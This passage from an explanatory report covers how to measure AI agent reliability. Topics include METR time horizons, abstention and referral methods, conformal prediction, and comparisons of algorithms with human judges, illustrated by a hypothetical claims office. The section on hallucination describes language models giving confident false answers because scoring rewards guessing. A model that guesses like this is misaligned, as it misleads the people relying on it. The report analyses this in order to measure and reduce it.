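The headline comparison between accuracy and reliability needs some caution because their scales differ so much. Twelve of the 15 agents on the tracker already score above 0.9 for robustness. Raising that score from 0.92 to 1 would add less than 0.03 to the overall reliability average, so the average could not have risen as fast as accuracy did. The separate results for consistency and for discrimination on GAIA are better evidence that reliability has lagged.

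### What the study leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of real work, and they used a single harness for each. A different harness could change the results considerably, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Other researchers might choose different measures or separate reliability from capability differently. Reducing random variation may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The study does not include Astra or any other model released after May 2026.

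Reliability engineers usually define reliability more specifically, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not use this definition because a general-purpose agent can receive almost any request, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer be valid when the model, its instructions or its tools change.

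The claims office can meet these conditions more easily than the developer of a general-purpose agent can, because it knows which claims it receives and what counts as a wrong decision. It could, for instance, require an agent to decide 97% of ordinary claims correctly over a year and never pay the wrong account, and then test the exact version it plans to use.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

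One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that a good enough agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report 100% confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect agent, but say that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep making benchmarks harder as agents improve. An imperfect agent's accuracy does not show whether it fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones.

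The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises, because higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. For an agent with average accuracy a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring consistency separately would add little for an agent that was right 99% of the time. Measuring safety would still be essential, since the few remaining errors could be severe.

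More reliability is not always better. A person who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that always takes the same route to an answer may cope badly when something blocks that route. The researchers suggest leaving out any measure that conflicts with the system's purpose.

### How METR's time horizon depends on the required success rate

The length of task an agent can handle also depends on the success rate a user requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model itself may finish them much faster.

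METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

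where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values imply k is about 0.58. The same curve gives horizons for higher success rates.

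| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last two rows only illustrate how fast the horizon shrinks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

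In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. Both can be right, because the growth rate helps forecast progress, but an office deciding what to delegate today needs the horizon at the success rate it requires.

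A 50% success rate can also come from an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, one that succeeds half the time on every task, or a mixture of the two. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who regularly uses it for one kind of two-hour task may therefore find that it almost always works or almost never does.

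### How precise the horizons are

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes (95% confidence interval 170 to 729). GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR has since corrected a calculation error, so its current values may differ.

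Newer models have longer horizons, which are harder to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with too few failures to determine the upper limit. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

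The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), an analyst writing as ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

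The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with length. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that range, where a small change in success rate could correspond to a large change in minutes, so the figure is probably much less exact than it looks.

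Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. In November 2026, it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models designed tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

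A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle benefit claims, which involve incomplete letters, disputed facts and judgement. The office could still use the method by timing its officers on a sample of claims and checking how the agent's success rate falls on claims that take officers longer.

### Whether one measure predicts another

Testing would be much cheaper if a good result on one measure meant good results on the others. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published an analysis of this question by researchers at Stanford University. They evaluated more than 500 image classifiers on three tasks: recognising animal species, detecting cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. They used five measures:

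- accuracy on images like those in the training data
- accuracy on somewhat different images
- the ability to recognise images unlike any in training
- calibration
- resistance to images that someone has altered to fool the system.

The researchers tried many changes to the training data, design and training method, but almost all of them improved only one measure. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped with somewhat different images but gave no clear improvement in calibration or in recognising unfamiliar images. A vendor that reports better calibration has therefore not shown that its system will do better at another hospital.

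The main exception was pre-training, in which developers train a model on a large collection of general data before adapting it to the task. This raised the combined score by more than 10% over models trained from scratch, but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar images. Models trained on both pictures and text did best. Today's language models are all pre-trained, so a buyer of an agent already has this advantage and cannot use it to choose between products.

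Princeton's published scores for 15 agents allow a rough check on whether the same holds for language-model agents. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy, calculated from those scores.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.82 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 | −0.11 to 0.77 |
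| Robustness to rewording | 0.12 | −0.41 to 0.60 |

Only calibration follows accuracy closely, and part of that link may come from how calibration error is calculated. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 0.73 if it is right 17% of the time, but only 0.10 if it is right 80% of the time. The error falls even though the agent's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

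With so few agents, the other correlations are too uncertain to show whether accuracy predicts the other measures moderately well or not at all. But an agent can be strong on one measure and weak on another. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has one of the highest scores for outcome consistency (0.85) but is tied for the lowest for discrimination (0.54, where 0.5 is chance). An office that ran every claim automatically might choose it for its accuracy and consistency. An office that planned to have officers check the agent's least confident answers would do better with the agent that is right 74.6% of the time and scores 0.75 for discrimination, provided the office had enough officers.

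## Making a system refer the cases it cannot handle

An office can still use a system that is unreliable on novel claims if the system abstains from deciding them and the office refers them to an officer. Nobody knows the right answer when a claim arrives, so the system needs another basis for abstaining. It can use its own confidence, the distance between the new claim and its training data, or a cut-off based on its past errors. Novel claims tend to violate the assumptions behind each method.

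### Confidence thresholds

Most classifiers calculate a raw score z for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all answers j

The system picks the answer with the highest probability and uses that probability as its confidence score. If a claim has a raw score of 3 for paying and 1 for refusing, the probability of paying is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%. An office that refers claims with confidence below 90% would refer this one.

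To choose a threshold, the office runs the system on past claims with known answers. For each possible threshold it calculates two quantities, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) defines as follows:

coverage = cases decided / all cases

selective risk = wrong decisions / cases decided

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better, and also reports the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

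The table gives four points on a curve for the hypothetical claims office, assuming that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones quite well on familiar claims but not at all on novel ones.

| Claims the system decides | Errors on familiar claims | Errors on novel claims | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (100%) | 196 | 80 | 2.8% |
| 9,500 (95%) | 100 | 76 | 1.9% |
| 9,000 (90%) | 60 | 72 | 1.5% |
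| 8,000 (80%) | 25 | 64 | 1.1% |

Referring the least confident fifth of claims cuts the error rate by more than half, but the system still decides 160 of the 200 novel claims and gets 64 of those 160 wrong. Novel claims account for 29% of the errors in the first row and 72% in the last.

### Confident errors on novel cases

A system's confidence can be high on a novel case because the probabilities it assigns to the possible decisions must add up to 100%, and none is set aside for the possibility that the case is unlike anything in training. A system that has learned to refuse claims without receipts will give refusal a high score whether the claimant never bought the goods or lost the receipts in a fire.

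*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested how well classifiers abstain on unfamiliar data, using artificial data and tumour slides from a hospital system that had supplied no training images. It compared each classifier with an ideal one of the same accuracy, which would accept all its right answers before any of its wrong ones. As the test data differed more from the training data, the gap between the two widened, and abstention no longer separated easy cases from hard ones.

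Better calibration did not close the gap. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the raw scores by the same number, which makes stated confidence more accurate on average. But for yes-or-no decisions it leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, so an office that refers the 5% of claims with the lowest confidence would still refer the same claims. Combining several separately trained networks did improve the order.

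### Distance from the training data

A novelty detector ignores whether the system is confident and measures how unusual the case is. One common version works like this:

1. Run the training cases through the system and record its features for each one. These are the numbers it calculates just before its final scores (512 of them per image in *ShiftGuard*).
2. Calculate the average of the features, μ, and a table of how they vary together, Σ.
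3. For a new case with features h, calculate the Mahalanobis distance, d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].
4. Refer the case if d is above a cut-off, such as the distance that only 5% of held-back familiar cases exceed.

The formula measures each difference relative to how much that feature usually varies. Suppose a detector uses two unrelated features, the amount of a claim and the delay in filing it. A claim that is three standard deviations above the average amount and one above the average delay has a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. Other detectors measure the distance to the most similar training cases or look for unusual patterns among the features.

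Novel cases are easy to detect when they look completely different from familiar ones. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested programs that separate photographs of the retina from other images, such as chest X-rays, that might enter an eye clinic's system by mistake. A simple program using 39 measurements, including roundness and dark corners, achieved an AUC of 1.000. However, it had trained on examples of both groups. A photograph of a retina with an unfamiliar disease would also still be round with dark corners, so those two measurements would not identify it as novel.

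The method works only if the features include whatever makes the case novel. The form has no field for the fire victim's letter, so her claim is close to the training data. A simple rule would work better here, such as referring every claim that has an attachment the system cannot read.

### Novel cases and wrong answers

A detector can identify novel cases almost perfectly and still predict errors poorly. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, Sevi and Laulainen (2026) studied three machine-learning models that predict the energy of crystal structures. Laboratories use such models to choose which candidate materials to analyze with computationally intensive physics calculations.

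The detector, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, separated 1,225 structures in an established database from 300 in a newer collection with an AUC of at least 0.995 for all three models. But the correlations between a structure's novelty and the size of the model's error were only 0.32, −0.10 and 0.16, so one model's errors were slightly smaller on the more novel structures.

The novelty score was of some use. Sevi and Laulainen found five combinations of a model and a chemistry (a set of elements), out of 105, in which the model ranked structures badly. Checking the ten most novel chemistries would have found three of the five, compared with an average of 1.4 for ten chemistries chosen at random. But the score did not flag a failure on compounds of manganese, sodium and oxygen, which ranked between 19th and 24th of 35 for novelty. These results show that the problem exists, but five bad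 combinations are too few to estimate how common it is.

A system can fail on a familiar kind of case that it never learned properly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that a model fails to learn because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Measuring how far a case is from the training data would not reveal this failure, because the sign is in the data.

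### Accuracy and novelty detection in 56 models

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether more accurate image classifiers are also better at recognising novel images. They used 56 versions of one classifier, all with the same design and training images but different training methods. They combined each version with 21 novelty detectors and tried them on eight sets of novel images.

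Detection of novel images improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Across all 56 versions, the correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.04. Some methods that raise accuracy push the features of different images closer together, which makes novel images harder to separate from familiar ones.

No detector was best for every version, and several worked best with the standard version, which their designers had probably used to develop them. An office should therefore test its detector again whenever the developer retrains the model, even if the new model is more accurate. The study covers only one design in depth, but a preliminary check on a newer type of image model agreed with its main findings.

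Krumpl and colleagues also compared how well three kinds of score detect errors and novelty. All figures in the table are AUCs, so 0.5 means chance performance.

| Score | Separates right from wrong answers on familiar images | Separates novel images from familiar ones the model got right | Separates novel images from familiar ones the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
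| Distance to similar training images | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Patterns among the features | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Confidence is by far the best of the three scores at finding errors on familiar images, but it often fails to separate those errors from novel images. The score based on feature patterns detects novel images equally well in both comparisons but is no better than chance at finding errors on familiar ones. A system that has to catch both errors on familiar cases and novel cases therefore needs more than one score.

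### What the claims office's detector would refer

Suppose the claims office has a detector that flags 70% of novel claims and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

| | Novel claims | Familiar claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to an officer | 140 | 490 | 630 |
| Decided by the system | 60 | 9,310 | 9,370 |

Officers receive 630 claims a year, of which only 22% are novel. The share is low because novel claims have a low base rate, the same problem that made most alarms false in the screening test. For half of the referrals to be novel, the detector would have to flag no more than 1.4% of familiar claims. In a year when 10% of claims are novel, the same detector would refer 1,150 claims, and 61% of them would be novel. A sudden rise in referrals is therefore a useful warning that novel claims may have become more common.

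If the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often within each group, the 630 referrals include 56 of the 80 novel claims that the system would get wrong, but only about 10 of the 196 familiar ones. Referring the 500 claims with the lowest confidence instead removes 96 familiar errors and four novel ones. If the office used both rules and they flagged claims independently, it would refer about 1,100 claims and leave about 118 errors in the claims the system decides, down from 276. Whether that is worth the officers' time depends on how long referrals take and how serious the errors are.

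### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to decide which answers the system can rule out. With 99 past claims and a target of 90%, the office would do the following:

1. Choose 99 claims that have known right decisions and played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right decision.
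3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new claim, work out what the error score would be if paying were right and if refusing were right, and keep each decision whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
5. Let the system decide if exactly one decision remains, and refer the claim otherwise.

If the cut-off is 0.40, the system keeps any decision to which it gives a probability of at least 60%. It would pay a claim if it gave paying a probability of 90%, but it would refer a claim with probabilities of 55% and 45%, because it would keep neither decision. With a stricter target of 99%, the cut-off would be the largest of the 99 scores. If that score were 0.80, the system would keep any decision with a probability of at least 20%. It would then keep both decisions for the second claim and again refer it.

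The 90th score works because, if the new claim comes from the same source as the 99, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It has a 90% chance of falling in one of the first 90, in which case the system keeps the right decision. For n calibration cases, the office takes the score in position (n + 1) × target, rounded up.

This argument requires only that the new claim and the calibration cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The system need not be accurate or well calibrated. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes an extension, conformal risk control, that limits other kinds of loss on average under the same assumption.

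The 90% is the share of all cases in which the system keeps the right decision, so the system can be wrong on more than 10% of the cases it decides. Suppose it keeps both decisions for 5,000 of 10,000 claims and a single decision for the other 5,000, and 1,000 of those single decisions are wrong. It has kept the right decision for 90% of all claims, but it is wrong on 20% of those it decides. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 calibration cases, the true figure for a particular sample would usually be between 83% and 95%.

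For novel claims, the more serious problem is that 90% is an average over all claims. The system could meet the guarantee by keeping the right decision for 91.8% of familiar claims and for none of the fire victims' claims, which are the novel 2% (0.98 × 91.8% ≈ 90%).

### Adjusting conformal prediction for shift

The office can calculate a separate cut-off for novel claims. With the 92 novel claims from its audit, it would take the 84th smallest score (93 × 0.9, rounded up). This restores the 90% rate for novel claims, but the system may have to refer most of them. It is wrong on 40% of novel claims, so if its confidence does not separate right decisions from wrong ones, it can decide at most about a quarter of them (10% / 40%). The office must also recognise novel claims when they arrive, and its detector misses 30% of them. If a kind of claim has fewer than nine calibration cases, the required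 position is beyond the last score, so the system has to keep both decisions and refer every such claim.

Another correction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the ones now arriving. Suppose fire claims make up two of the 99 calibration cases but 20% of new claims after a fire. Each of the two then counts about ten times as much as before, and each of the other 97 counts slightly less. The 99 cases are then only about as informative as 38 equally weighted ones, so the cut-off is less certain. Like reweighting training data, this method fails if the right answer for given inputs has changed, as it does after a fire.

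The office could instead recalibrate the cut-off on recent cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) takes this approach for language models that choose between options. It aims to keep selective risk below a limit as conditions change, and assumes that a batch of cases with known answers may arrive after each change. In the claims office, officers would have to decide that batch themselves, and the system would use an outdated cut-off until they finished.

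No correction works for every possible shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* warns that ranges of possible answers can become too wide to be useful. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that any guarantee under an arbitrary shift requires either assuming something about how the cases change or letting the system decline to act on some of them.

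### How often language models decline to answer

A language model can also abstain by writing "I don't know" or asking for missing information. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test launched in October 2026, measures whether models do this on factual questions in fields such as law and health. The first version gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

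Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. It gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it did not get right, which implies that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Fable is better.

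A low rate of wrong answers alone does not show that a model knows its limits, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the test, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Some questions have no right answer as posed, because they omit a necessary fact or contain a false premise. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, contains about 35,000 such questions, according to *AgentAbstain* (2026). *EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench's finding that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites its finding that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but newer models should be tested in the same way. The test should also include answerable questions,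 because an agent that refers everything is not useful.

### Why training and scoring encourage guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces confident false answers first to how language models learn. In initial training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. It can learn spelling from the many examples in that text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

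OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* proves that, in a simplified setting, a model's error rate on facts such as birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses the same reasoning as Turing's estimate of unseen kinds. It covers models only after their initial training. Later training can teach them to decline to answer, so the paper argues that false answers are not inevitable.

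Later training can also encourage guessing. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Most benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than its GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors.

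A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)L on average by answering. Answering is worthwhile only when

p > L / (1 + L)

This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

### Asking twice and stating the penalty

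Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The shares of wrong answers below are derived from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
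| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who competes on accuracy therefore has a reason not to use it.

The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models exist, but an office should not assume that an agent told to answer only when it is 90% sure will follow that instruction accurately.

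Asking twice also works only if the agent's errors vary between attempts. On yes-or-no decisions, the invented erratic agent, which has a 10% chance of error on each attempt, would give two different answers 18% of the time, and only 1.2% of its matching answers would be wrong. The steady agent, which always fails the same 10% of tasks, would always give the same answer twice, so asking again would leave its error rate at 10%.

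### Training models to decline

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model whose prompt includes the credit it will get for answering "I don't know". During training, this ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 of the credit for a right answer, so the same model could learn to abstain more or less often, as the user required.

Training a model to decline questions may not carry over to new kinds of question, which is where an office needs it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on examples of declining transfers poorly to other fields, and that further training for another purpose can weaken its effect. If a vendor adapts an agent to the office's own claims, the office should test again how often the agent declines.

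*PhantomBench* found that how a model responds to questions about things that do not exist is a good guide to how it responds to questions about rare but real ones. This suggests an inexpensive test, in which the claims office invents a hardship rule, mentions it in some test claims and counts how often the agent applies the rule instead of questioning it or referring the claim. An agent that often applies invented rules would probably also make up answers about real rules that seldom come up.

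## Comparing the system with the people who decide now

Referring a novel claim to an officer helps only if the officer is more likely than the system to decide it correctly. The invented claims office knows that its officers are right on 85% of novel claims and its system on 60%. A real office may never have measured how accurate its staff are, and may assume that experienced people handle unusual cases well. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for more than 70 years, and the experts have seldom been more accurate.

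### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, someone puts the facts into a formula or table based on past cases. The two methods differ only in how they combine the facts, so a psychiatrist's impression from an interview can be one of the numbers in the formula.

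Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Many more studies followed, and in a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that these had overwhelmingly come out the same way.

In a meta-analysis of 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl classify the same studies as 64 wins for the formula, 64 near ties and eight wins for the experts. They attribute the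 eight exceptions to chance and to the extra information that the experts had.

Experts rarely beat formulas in these comparisons, but almost half of the comparisons were ties, so the results don't show that formulas usually beat experts. The results are also averages over all the cases in each study, so an expert could do worse on average and still be better on the few cases that the formula doesn't fit.

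### Why simple formulas do well

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, offered an explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated at 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the same students. A plain sum of three standardised measures (test scores, grades and the quality of the student's previous college) correlated at 0.48 with those later ratings.

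The exact weights matter little because the measures tend to rise and fall together. A student with high grades usually has high test scores too, so moving some weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking.

A formula also gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts. Suppose a person weighs the facts exactly as the formula does, but with some random variation from day to day. Then

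person's correlation with the outcome = formula's correlation × √r

where r is the correlation between two judgements that the person makes of the same files on different days. If the formula's correlation is 0.50 and r is 0.6, the person's is only 0.39. This also explains an odd result from 1970, when Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses of individual clinicians and found that most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

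### Broken legs

Meehl knew that a formula could miss a decisive fact. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the formula, even though it has worked well before. Broken legs are too rare in the data for the formula to include them, but a person immediately understands that the injury will probably keep the professor at home.

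The fire service's letter in the claims office is a broken leg in this sense. It comes from a trustworthy source and completely changes what the missing receipts mean. Most reasons for disagreeing with a formula are weaker, such as an officer finding a claimant's tone evasive or remembering a similar claim that turned out to be false.

In a 1989 review, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. For a yes-or-no decision, overriding reduces errors only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. The claims office's system is wrong on 2.76% of all claims, so to reduce errors its officers would have to pick out claims on which the system is more than 18 times as likely to be wrong as on the average claim.

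Suppose officers override 200 of the system's decisions on instinct, of which 60 were wrong and 140 right. Errors rise from 276 to 356. If they instead override only the 40 refusals in which the claimant enclosed an official letter, and 36 of those were wrong, errors fall to 244. The officers do better in the second case because they have a strict test for which exceptional facts justify an override.

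### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of the system with the officers should use the same cases for both. Once the claims office starts using the novelty detector described earlier, its officers will receive 630 claims, 140 of them novel, and the system will decide the rest. The officers will be right on about 92.8% of their claims and the system on about 97.8% of its claims. The system's lead will look twice as large as it was when both decided every claim, but only because the officers now get the harder claims.

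To test whether the system or the people combine facts better, a study should also give both the same information. To test which should decide real claims, it should give each what they would have at work, so the people would see letters that the system can't read. An office may learn little about one question from a study that answers the other.

Whether algorithms predict reoffending better than people depends on the test conditions. Dressel and Farid had reported that people with no legal training predicted it as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms did better on three other datasets, especially when participants were not told after each answer whether it was right. Algorithms also did better when both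 they and the participants had more information. Judges do not get immediate feedback in court, so the original experiment probably overstated how well people predict reoffending compared with algorithms.

A fair comparison must also hold constant the balance between the two kinds of error. A judge who jails more defendants before trial will see fewer of them commit crimes, but that doesn't make her better at telling who is dangerous. The usual solution is to compare her with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

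### Outcomes known only for people who were released

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Researchers can observe pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, only among defendants who were released, so they don't know what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

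Suppose a judge and an algorithm each consider the same 1,000 defendants and each choose 800 to release. (The numbers are made up.) The court follows the judge.

| Decision | Defendants | Known misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 700 | 84 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 36 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 100 | Unknown |
| Both detain | 100 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is (84 + 36) / 800, or 15%. The algorithm's rate depends on the 100 defendants in the third row, and ranges from 10.5% if none of them would have misbehaved to 23% if all of them would have. The algorithm is better than the judge only if fewer than 36 of them would have misbehaved.

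The judge may have jailed these 100 because she read about a threat to a witness, which the algorithm's data leave out, so it would be careless to assume that they would have behaved like the 700 whom both sides released. That assumption would give the algorithm a rate of 12%, but it would hide the cases in which the judge knew something useful.

Dawes's admissions example has a similar gap, because teachers never rated the applicants the committee rejected. If the committee was good at spotting weak applicants, the correlation of 0.19 between its ratings and the teachers' ratings of admitted students understates its skill.

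Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City and used differences between judges to get around part of the problem. Courts there assign cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Researchers can take the 90 defendants released by lenient judges, remove the ten that the algorithm ranks as riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by strict judges. The outcomes are known for both groups because everyone in them was released.

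Their algorithm did considerably better than the judges. In one simulation, it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. The economist Mullainathan, one of the researchers, says judges released many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

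These gains are estimates for a policy that no court tried. The largest figures also rely on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the comparison between lenient and strict judges covers only the release rates that judges actually use.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Most courts that use such an algorithm let the judge make the final decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether this improves decisions. They examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant a risk score from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

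The researchers needed to know how much misconduct would have followed if the court had obeyed the algorithm. They estimated it in three steps:

1. Take all defendants below a given risk score. For each judge, plot the share of them she released against the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to 100%, where a judge would release everyone in the group. Case assignment was close to random, so this gives the misconduct rate for the whole group.
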